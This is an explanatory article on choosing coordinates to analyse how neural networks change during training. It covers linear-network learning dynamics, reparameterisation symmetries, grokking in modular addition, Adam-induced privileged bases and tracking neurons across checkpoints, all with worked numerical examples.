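# Choosing Coordinates for Analysing How Neural Networks Change During Training

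## What does it mean to choose coordinates for a training run?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with random weights and changes them a little at a time, usually to reduce the network's error on the latest batch of examples. After enough steps, the function does something useful. A language model, for example, predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers who try to explain how such networks work have mostly studied the final weights, but newer research studies the training itself. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) likens the older work to the anatomy of a mature organism and the newer work to embryology.

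During training, a network with a billion weights passes through a long series of states, each of which is a list of a billion numbers. Nobody can read such lists, so researchers describe a training run using far fewer quantities, such as how active certain neurons are, how much the network depends on certain attention heads, or how large the error is on certain kinds of input. A *coordinate* is one of these quantities, used to describe the network's state at one moment in training. The *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of these states, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Researchers measure coordinates at checkpoints, so they only sample the trajectory, and which changes they will notice between samples depends on the coordinates they choose.

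### Three descriptions of one network

The weights are a complete description, since anyone who has them and knows how the network connects them can compute everything else, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Another description records the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) treats the activations at one layer as a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A third description keeps only the function, meaning which output goes with which input. In practice this is also a table, because nobody can try every input, so any conclusion about the function depends on the inputs chosen.

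One of these descriptions can show a change when another does not. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer alone explains the difference. But two networks can give similar outputs from quite dissimilar activations. Both points also apply to two checkpoints of one network.

### The parts of a transformer

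Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer adds something to it and passes it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a running sum, which for a network of two layers comes to

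h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

Here h₀ is the vector for the input token, each A is the output of a layer's attention and each M is the output of its MLP. The formula omits a rescaling step that changes how much each term counts. A layer's attention consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the other available positions in the text are to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. An *MLP*, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

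A *neuron* is a single entry in a vector of activations. Neurons are easy to list but often hard to label, because one neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A *dictionary feature* is one item in a large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained on the network's activations. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of these items. The word "feature" on its own is ambiguous, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of it: for neurons, directions in activation space, dictionary items and the nodes of a circuit.

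A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that suffices for the network's behaviour on a task. Researchers find out which components belong in it by *ablation*, which means removing or replacing a component's contribution and measuring what happens. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) expresses the result as an indirect effect, the score on a normal run minus the score with the replacement. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 on a normal run and 0.3 when a researcher replaces one head's output, that head's indirect effect is 0.5. The number depends on the replacement, which may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from an input with a different answer. It can also understate what the head normally does, since other heads sometimes compensate for the missing one.

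### Directions, shares and R-squared

Many coordinates are *directions*, fixed combinations of weights or neurons that change together. The usual tool for finding them is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Suppose a network has only two weights and somebody records how far each one moves in two stretches of training:

| | Weight a | Weight b |
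|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–100 | 4 | 2 |
| Steps 101–200 | 2 | 4 |

SVD splits this table into one with rows (3, 3) and (3, 3) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two weights rise together in the larger pattern and move in opposite directions in the smaller one. Each pattern combines a direction in the weights, a profile over time and a size, called its singular value. The singular values here are 6 and 2. Their squares, 36 and 4, add up to 40, which is the sum of the squared entries in the original table. The direction in which both weights rise equally therefore accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the change.

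To find the *principal components*, we subtract the average row and then do the same computation. The average row is (3, 3), so subtracting it leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Along the leading direction, one weight now increases as the other decreases, and this direction accounts for all the remaining variation.

*R-squared* measures how well an approximation fits. It is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared size of the data. If we approximate both rows of the table by (3, 3), the squared error is 4. If we measure the size of the data from zero, R-squared is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. If we measure it from the average row, which is the more common convention, R-squared is 1 − 4/4 = 0, because (3, 3) is the average row. The same approximation explains 90% of this training run or none of it, depending on the convention, so a percentage in a paper is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers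 subtracted first.

### Internals, functions and mixtures of the two

A *representation-based coordinate* describes the network's internals. Examples include the activity of a neuron, the indirect effect of a head, and the network's position along a direction in its activations or weights. A *function-based coordinate* describes how the network's response varies over inputs, whichever internal parts produce it. One example is the error rate on sums that involve carrying.

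Some quantities combine information about the network's internals with information about the function it computes. For example, we can move the weights a small distance along some direction and record how strongly the output responds on each input. The direction is internal, while the pattern of responses is a property of the function. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) does this for prominent directions of weight change in small arithmetic tasks. It finds that these directions correspond to simple patterns over the inputs but not to localised structure in the weights or activations, and suggests that the main objects of learning may exist at the level of functions. Arithmetic has tidy patterns to find, so this is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but it shows how much the choice of coordinate can affect what an analysis finds. Gradients are also mixed,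 since they measure how the error would respond to small internal changes.

### Why the unit must come first

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers cannot put off choosing a unit of analysis and let the data reveal the right one. Even methods that need no labels assume something about which parts of the network to study, and if a network stores information in directions that combine several neurons, studying neurons one at a time will not reveal it. A learned dictionary does not settle the choice either, because its features are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes.

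The trade-offs are fairly well understood for finished networks. Mueller and colleagues describe them for four kinds of unit: whole layers are few but opaque, neurons are numerous but polysemantic, attention heads are easy to list but do several jobs at once, and directions are expressive but infinitely many, so finding them requires an extra model or a prior hypothesis. None of these considerations involves time, and a unit that works very well for explaining what a network does now can work badly for explaining how it came to do it.

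The unit that a coordinate measures may not exist early in training. An *induction head* is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. At the first step, the head is only a block of random weights and doesn't yet do this. Kendiukhov recounts a study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in every model with more than one layer. A coordinate that scores heads for induction will stay near its minimum until then, so it shows when the change happened but little about what led up to it.

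A role may also move from one component to another during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) followed three heads in layer 7 of a language model on one task. One head contributed early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and a third still helped at the end of training. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the result. The paper's step-by-step search found a smallest circuit of 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at step 143,000, so tracing the final circuit back through training would miss at least eleven of the early components.

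However, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads in a model with 14 million weights kept their copying behaviour throughout training, even when the researchers altered the data. A head that appears to change function may also just be shifting the balance between several functions it performs. *Beyond Components* (2025) applied SVD inside single heads and found separate directions with separate functions, including three in one head.

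A third possibility is that the unit is left over from earlier in training. Neurons that respond to a single class of output once seemed a promising way to understand image networks. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how one group then found that such neurons harm performance, and another traced them to an early phase of training that the network had since outgrown. The paper argues that if the neurons in a mechanism keep changing while the mechanism persists, then "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description, and a theory should use units that stay the same. This is sensible up to a point, but a description so coarse that nothing in it ever changes can't be used to study how training changes the network.

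### Five tests for a coordinate

A good unit stays recognisable while its value changes, and it relates to what the network does. Five questions make these two requirements more precise.

1. Identity: does the coordinate refer to the same thing at different checkpoints?
2. Reparameterisation: does it survive a change of weights that leaves the function unchanged?
3. Intervention: does acting on it change behaviour?
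4. Coverage: how much of the total change does it account for?
5. Prediction: does it forecast later change?

A neuron or feature can stay the same in one respect while changing in another. Neuron 12 of layer 3 keeps its position in the network throughout training, even if it comes to respond to different inputs. For dictionary features, *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that the firing pattern (which inputs activate the feature) settles early, while the decoder direction (the vector the feature adds to the reconstructed activation) keeps changing through most of training. A claim that a feature persisted should therefore include the criterion for persistence.

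The reparameterisation test checks whether a coordinate stays the same when the weights change but the function the network computes does not, so that such a change isn't mistaken for learning. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged but changes every coordinate tied to either neuron's index. Coordinates based only on the function always pass. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) uses this approach, grouping together all the weight settings that compute the same function. A coordinate that fails the test can still be useful, because training acts on the weights, and two networks that compute the same function may learn differently as training continues.

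Intervention separates what a network uses from what merely accompanies its behaviour. A small classifier can often read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations, but Kendiukhov stresses that this alone does not show that the network uses it. The usual test is ablation at a checkpoint. A more demanding test is to intervene during training and observe what follows. Chen and colleagues, whose work Biderman and colleagues cite in their position paper, changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure and confirmed that this structure caused a later jump in grammatical ability.

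R-squared measures coverage as a share of some total, so its meaning depends on what that total is. A direction may account for most of the movement in the weights and hardly affect the outputs, or the reverse. A direction with a low share can still be important if that share includes the one behaviour that somebody cares about.

Prediction is the easiest test to pass by accident. If researchers compute their directions from the whole trajectory, the directions already contain information from the later checkpoints they are supposed to predict, so a fair test uses only the checkpoints available at the time. Even then, as the position paper warns, a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything.

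Few coordinates will pass all five. The average error over a test set stays the same under any reparameterisation, and its final value is fairly predictable, but it can't be ablated because it isn't a part of the network. A neuron is simple to ablate, but the number that identifies it is arbitrary.

### The Pythia models

These tests need checkpoints, preferably ones that other people have also used. For language models, the common source is *Pythia*, a suite that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for this purpose. It has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million weights (6 layers of 8 heads) to 12 billion (36 layers of 40 heads). They trained one model of each size on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and another on a copy without near-duplicates. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in all. Every model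 has 154 public checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step. The suite has since gained smaller models. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used eight sizes, including versions with 14 and 31 million weights, at 18 checkpoints each.

Within each version of the data, Pythia models of all sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model at a given step cannot come from the data. If a change appears at the same step in every size, it might be partly due to the order of the text, and comparing sizes will not reveal this.

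The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what an analysis can show. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form abruptly in other models between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400 at Pythia's batch size. Pythia has one checkpoint in that interval, at step 2,000. If its models form induction heads on a similar schedule, the public checkpoints show them before and after the change but only once during it, whichever coordinates one chooses. Because the data and training code are public, a researcher who needs more detail can retrain one of the smaller models and save checkpoints more often.

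## Why can one training run look simple in some coordinates and complicated in others?

The smallest neural network with a hidden layer has two weights. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂, so its output is y = w₂w₁x. It can only compute a straight line through the origin, with slope s = w₁w₂. Suppose the correct slope is a positive number σ and training reduces the *loss* (σ − s)²/2. We can solve this network's training exactly, and the solution is much simpler in some coordinates than in others.

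### Two weights and one slope

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls as that weight changes. If the steps are very small, the weights obey

dw₁/dt = w₂(σ − s)

dw₂/dt = w₁(σ − s)

where t is training time. Each weight's speed depends on the other weight, so we can't follow either one alone. For the slope, the product rule gives

ds/dt = w₁(dw₂/dt) + w₂(dw₁/dt) = (w₁² + w₂²)(σ − s)

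This still contains the weights. But the quantity c = w₁² − w₂² never changes, because its rate of change is 2w₁w₂(σ − s) − 2w₂w₁(σ − s) = 0. And since (w₁² + w₂²)² = c² + 4s², we can write

ds/dt = √(c² + 4s²) · (σ − s)

In the coordinates s and c, one quantity stays constant and the other follows an equation of its own.

If the weights start out equal and positive, c = 0 and the equation becomes ds/dt = 2s(σ − s). This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Its solution is

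s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2σt))

where s₀ is the slope at the start. With σ = 1 and s₀ = 0.01, the network has learned half the slope when 99e^(−2t) = 1, which happens at t = 2.30.

| Training time t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope s | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| ln(s/(σ − s)) | −4.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The slope barely moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off. The bottom row contains the same information on a different scale, and it rises by exactly 2 per unit of time. Whether this run has a sudden transition depends on which row one plots.

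To predict how the slope will change, we need to know the constant c as well as the current slope. A network with w₁ = w₂ = 0.1 and a network with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.01 both have a slope of 0.01, so they compute the same function. But in the second network c is almost 1, and the slope initially grows 50 times as fast as in the first. It reaches the halfway point at about t = 0.59, with no plateau.

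### From two weights to matrices

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that a much larger linear network can behave like many separate copies of this problem. Their basic network multiplies an input vector by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂, with no nonlinear function in between. The useful coordinates come from the *input-output correlation matrix*, which records how strongly each output goes with each input in the training data. SVD splits this matrix into *modes*, each pairing a pattern over the inputs with a pattern over the outputs, with a strength σ. Under the right conditions, the network's strength s along each mode follows the logistic equation above, with that mode's σ as its target. Learning a mode takes time roughly proportional to 1/σ, so the network learns the strongest modes first.

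Single weights mix the modes. Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has to learn the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). One mode responds to the sum of the inputs and has σ = 3, while the other responds to their difference and has σ = 1. Each input starts out connected to its own hidden neuron, and each hidden neuron to its own output, with weights of 0.1. All other weights start at zero. The network learns half of the sum mode by t = 0.95 and half of the difference mode by t = 2.30, and the strengths of both modes rise throughout.

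The weight from the first input to the second hidden neuron starts at zero, climbs to about 0.65 near t = 1.4, and then falls back to 0.37. It equals half the difference between the square roots of the two mode strengths, so it rises when the network learns the first mode and falls when it learns the second. Somebody who watched only this weight might wrongly think that the network had learned something and then partly forgotten it.

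The exact solution assumes a linear network trained with squared error, using all the data at every step and very small steps. The inputs must be uncorrelated and have equal variance, or else vary along the same axes as the modes. The initial weights must also line up with the modes, so that different modes don't compete for the same hidden neurons. Ordinary random weights don't satisfy this condition, but Saxe and colleagues found that the solution still approximated the learning curves of a linear network that started from small random weights, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. The solution was also reasonably close for a nonlinear network on the same task, which had 32 input patterns and a tree-like structure of categories. They warn that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

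Linear networks can only represent linear maps, however many layers they have. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats them as a tractable model of how depth affects learning, which seems the right way to use them. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, notes that they also reproduce several findings about how children learn concepts, such as broad categories separating before narrow ones. The modes' most important property for choosing coordinates is that they come from the training data, so a researcher can compute them before training and then check whether the network learns them in the predicted order.

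### Changes of weights that leave the function alone

The two-weight network also shows why weights can be misleading on their own. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes the weights but leaves the slope the same. Larger networks have many more of these *reparameterisation symmetries*, and three of them matter most here.

**Permuting neurons.** The swap of two neurons described earlier extends to any reordering of a layer's neurons. This mostly affects comparisons between separate training runs, where neuron 12 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another. Truong and Phan (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* when they compared five networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They rotated one network's activations to match another's as closely as possible on the same images, then transformed its final layer to keep its outputs the same. Even after this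 alignment, they could tell which network a final layer had come from in all 20 pairings. So the networks differed in more than the labelling of their neurons, though the comparison covered only five small networks.

**Rescaling ReLU units.** A *ReLU* is a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input becomes ten times as large, so does its output. We can therefore multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the network computes. A chart of the neuron's incoming weight sizes would still show a tenfold increase.

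**Inserting an invertible matrix between linear layers.** If R is an invertible matrix, then W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁), so replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this applies to an attention head's value and output matrices, since only their product affects the result. In a head with 32 internal dimensions, R has 32² = 1,024 entries to choose. A ReLU between the layers rules out most choices of R, which is one reason to treat individual neurons as special.

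More symmetries can appear on a particular dataset. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues show that if two ReLU neurons are on for exactly the same inputs, some mixtures of the two leave the network's outputs on that data unchanged.

Training can move a network along these symmetries. Plain gradient descent with tiny steps doesn't do this in the two-weight network, because it keeps c constant. But most large networks also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and makes c shrink exponentially. If the network has learned a slope of 1 with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, a small amount of weight decay will gradually bring both weights close to 1. The slope will hardly change, but a plot of the weights would make it look as if the network were still learning a great deal.

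### Grokking and modular addition

The best-known example of a run that looks different in different coordinates comes from a small transformer trained on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the count returns to 0 after 112, so the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

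The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, or *epochs*, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed rise is called *grokking*. Measured by accuracy, the network memorised the answers, made no progress for thousands of epochs, and then abruptly learned to add.

Nanda and colleagues took the final network apart to find out how it added. It turned out to place each number on a circle and add the angles. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers combine the sines and cosines of the two inputs, using the identity

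cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar one for the sine. The network then gives each possible answer n a score, or *logit*, proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − n)/113), which is largest when n is the correct sum. One frequency isn't enough in practice. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 of the maximum score. But k = 35 gives the same answer −0.990, so adding the two rules it out. This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

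These frequencies suggest a new set of coordinates. For each possible answer, the researchers arrange the logits in a table with a row for every a and a column for every b. A Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of waves, much as SVD rewrites a table as a sum of patterns, except that the waves are fixed in advance. At every checkpoint, they can then remove some of the waves, turn the rest back into logits and measure the loss. Nanda and colleagues did this in two ways:

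- For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the constant term and the waves at the five key frequencies. This measures how well the network would do if it relied on the circular method alone.
- For the *excluded loss*, they removed the key frequencies, kept everything else, and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this, so a rise in the excluded loss means that the network depends more on the circular method.

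| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; test loss and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly; restricted loss keeps falling; the weights shrink sharply |

So the network spent about 8,000 epochs building a method that didn't show up in test accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up, explains that noise from the memorised solution outweighed the general one. Test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes grokking in two-layer networks as having three stages, and attributes the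 removal of unneeded frequencies to weight decay.

The sudden change was real, but it was only the last part of the process. The network went from failing on new pairs to solving them, and Nanda and colleagues also found a sharp change in the weights during cleanup, when the embedding and output weights became concentrated on a few frequencies much faster than before.

### Can the right coordinates make anything look simple?

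A sceptic could object that Nanda and colleagues chose their coordinates after they knew the answer. They found the five frequencies in the final network and then measured those frequencies at earlier checkpoints. The sceptic would say that the network naturally appears to progress towards the solution, because Nanda and colleagues used that solution to define progress.

The objection also applies more generally, because with enough freedom to choose coordinates we can make any training run look simple. If a quantity only ever rises, we can replace each of its values with the time at which the run reached it. The new quantity then rises in a straight line whatever happened during the run, so the line is uninformative. Similarly, by choosing suitable coordinates for the inputs and outputs of a linear layer, we can always give its weight matrix a few ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere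 else. A trained layer and a random layer then look identical if they have the same *rank*, which is the number of independent directions they pass on. Finding a sparse, tidy structure is therefore not evidence of anything if the researcher could have used any coordinates.

I think this objection is right about smoothness. Changing only the scale can turn a gradual curve into an abrupt one, as it did for the two-weight network. But changing the scale of test accuracy can't separate two checkpoints with the same test accuracy. The excluded loss does separate them, so it contains information that test accuracy lacks.

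The objection that these measures rely on hindsight is harder to answer completely. Nanda and colleagues describe a version of the excluded loss that doesn't use the final network. They compute it separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies, take the largest value, and report broadly similar curves. This avoids having to choose frequencies, but it still assumes Fourier waves, which suit modular addition and may not suit anything else. Even within modular arithmetic, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the best Fourier measure of progress depends on the operation. A measure of how few frequencies dominate works well for addition, while multiplication needs a measure of the balance between sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures can't predict when grokking will happen. The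 modes of a linear network are better for prediction because they and their learning times follow from the data and the initial weights.

Causal tests offer a stronger defence of these coordinates, because removing the frequencies should have no special effect if they are only a convenient way to draw the curves. In the MLP's activations, ten directions carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. When they kept only those directions, the loss halved. They repeated the frequency ablations on the logits of four more networks with different random starts and got the same pattern, although each network used its own three or four frequencies. "The strength of frequency 14" is therefore a useful coordinate only for runs that use that frequency, while "the strength of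 the key frequencies" applies to all five.

They also changed how the network was trained. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never grokked, and without weight decay the excluded loss didn't rise either. These results support their account of why the circuit forms. But some networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, learned to add almost perfectly even though their embedding weights were not concentrated on a few frequencies. A researcher who tracked only that concentration would have missed what these networks learned.

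Another defence is to require that coordinates pass the reparameterisation test. The restricted and excluded losses pass it, even though researchers found them by studying the network's internals. However, the test doesn't determine which waves or patterns to use, so we need a rule that picks the coordinates without the researcher's help.

The *interaction basis*, which Bushnaq and colleagues propose, is such a rule for the activations in a layer. It uses two tables, both averaged over a dataset. One records how the activations vary together, and the other records how strongly small changes in them affect the network's final output. The procedure has two steps:

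1. Rotate and rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal size, dropping any direction in which they never vary.
2. Rotate again so that each direction affects the output separately, then rescale by the size of the effect and drop any direction that has none.

Inserting an invertible matrix before the layer's activations and undoing it afterwards doesn't change the directions the procedure finds, apart from their signs, unless two directions affect the output equally strongly. In that case, any rotation of the pair works equally well. In a linear network, the procedure amounts to an SVD. It would find the sum and difference modes of the two-input network above without anyone specifying them, except at the first step, when both modes have a strength of 0.01 and the procedure doesn't uniquely determine them.

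This answers the objection about unlimited freedom, at least for linear changes of coordinates, but it doesn't guarantee that the result will be understandable. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested a variant that looks at effects on the next layer instead of the final output. The variant isolated the relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and image classification. In two language models, GPT2-small and a model with about a million weights, the features were no easier to interpret than ordinary principal components, and the interactions between them remained fairly dense. The rule also depends on the current weights, so each checkpoint gets its own basis, and a researcher studying training still has to work out which direction at step 2,000 corresponds to which direction at step 1,000.

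## Can single neurons be followed through training, or only whole layers?

You can follow a neuron through training by its index, but it is harder to know whether the neuron is a meaningful unit. A layer with 512 neurons has one axis per neuron and infinitely many other directions that mix these axes. The axes deserve special attention only if something about the network makes them different from the other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that differ in this way a *privileged basis* in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

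### What makes an axis special

Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating an MLP's neurons changes what the network computes.

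The residual stream has no activation function applied to each coordinate separately. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so we could rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to cancel the rotation, as we could between any two linear layers. Each feature should then lie in an arbitrary direction and spread thinly over all the coordinates.

In real models, a few coordinates of the residual stream stand out anyway. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million weights and a 1,280-coordinate stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values. To test for special axes without choosing a threshold, they used *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If no axis is special, the entries of an activation vector should look like draws from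 a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

They then eliminated possible causes until only the optimiser was left. The heavy tails remained when they used a version of the normalisation step that treats all directions alike. Rotating a finished model hardly changed its loss, which counted against rounding errors. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. It learned just as well, and the extreme values appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for computing, not in the stream itself.

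Most language models train with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to give each weight its own step size. On the first step, every weight moves by the same amount. Suppose a model has two weights and the loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 1). Gradient descent moves the weights in that direction, while Adam moves them along (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45°, the steepest direction becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam moves along (1, −1), which changes only the first weight in the original axes. Gradient descent would take the same step with either set of axes.

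Caples and Neuhaus tested this explanation in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained a model with 12 million weights on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. But SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than their treatment of axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) makes a closer comparison. Its modified optimiser, OrthoAdam, still adapts the step sizes but computes the running averages in a rotated basis, which effectively removed the extreme values.

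The axes Adam uses also affect what a network learns. We can rotate an attention head's query and key matrices together without changing the function, as we can with its value and output matrices. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. With gradient descent the copies stayed equivalent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%.

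None of this makes the residual stream's coordinates meaningful. The models with random rotations trained equally well, which suggests that the special axes in the residual stream are a side effect of the optimiser. There is more reason to treat an MLP's neurons as meaningful coordinates, because the network's function depends on their axes.

### Do separate networks develop the same neurons?

If neuron axes matter, two networks that start from different random weights should develop similar neurons, though in a different order. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a way to test this. The method is to give both networks the same inputs, correlate every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in a layer of the other, and find the pairing with the highest average correlation. If the layers differ in size, a neuron can be split between several partners,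 which is why the matching is called soft.

They then rotate one network's activations step by step towards a random basis and recompute the score. If the neuron axes are arbitrary, the original basis should match no better than a rotated one. If both networks favour the same axes, the score should fall as the rotation grows. For example, two identical layers, each with two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, score 1. Rotating one layer by 45° turns each of its neurons into an equal mixture of the original two, and the score drops to 0.71.

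In networks that classify small images, the score was highest in the original basis and fell steadily as the basis was rotated. This happened in early and late layers, and in comparisons between runs with different random starts, between two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and between networks trained on different sets of images. So training favours some neurons over others for reasons that aren't specific to one random start. However, the score is an average over a whole layer, and a modest overlap is enough to put it above chance, so it doesn't establish that any particular neuron has a counterpart. The comparisons also used only finished networks, so they don't show whether a neuron keeps its role from one checkpoint to the next.

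### Why a neuron can change its role

An axis can be special even if it represents more than one thing. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. This works if the features rarely occur together. In the smallest case, one neuron stores two features by computing h = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

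| x₁ | x₂ | Neuron h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails only when both features are present, which happens in one input in 10,000 if each occurs independently in 1% of inputs. It lets the network represent two features with one neuron, which makes that neuron polysemantic.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features and reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When the features occurred often, a network with five dimensions kept the five most important of its 20 features and ignored the others. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them, in opposite pairs like the one above and, when the features were rarer still, in more complicated arrangements.

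These arrangements make it hard to follow a neuron through training. Replacing W with RW, where R is any rotation, leaves WᵀW unchanged, so all the features in the toy network can move to different mixtures of neurons without changing its output. Applying a nonlinear function to the neurons rules out this free rotation, but a neuron can still gain one feature and lose another as the layer fits in new features.

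Whether a neuron seems to have changed its role also depends on which activations we examine. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used an automated test of how well the inputs that activate a neuron belong together. Neurons scored about as well as learned dictionary features on their strongest activations, but their scores dropped noticeably when the test included weaker ones. So a neuron may keep its strongest response throughout training while its weaker responses change, or the reverse.

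They also count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. Many current language models use *gated* MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The input directions that produce the two signs are almost perpendicular, so the signs can have unrelated meanings, which a chart of the neuron's average activation would mix.

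### Finding the neurons that matter

Careful study of activations can still miss what a neuron does. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* used weight updates instead. The paper trained three-layer language models with 12.2 million weights and recorded how much each training example changed each weight at every step, which took 882 gigabytes. It then selected the largest changes and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them.

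For one neuron in the last layer, one of these words was "war". Ablating the neuron changed the prediction in 56% of the 232 cases in which the model predicted "war" before or after the ablation. Typically the model predicted "war" only after the ablation, so the neuron had been suppressing that prediction. But the neuron was not among the ten most or least active in its layer when the input was "war", so a search through the activations would probably have missed it.

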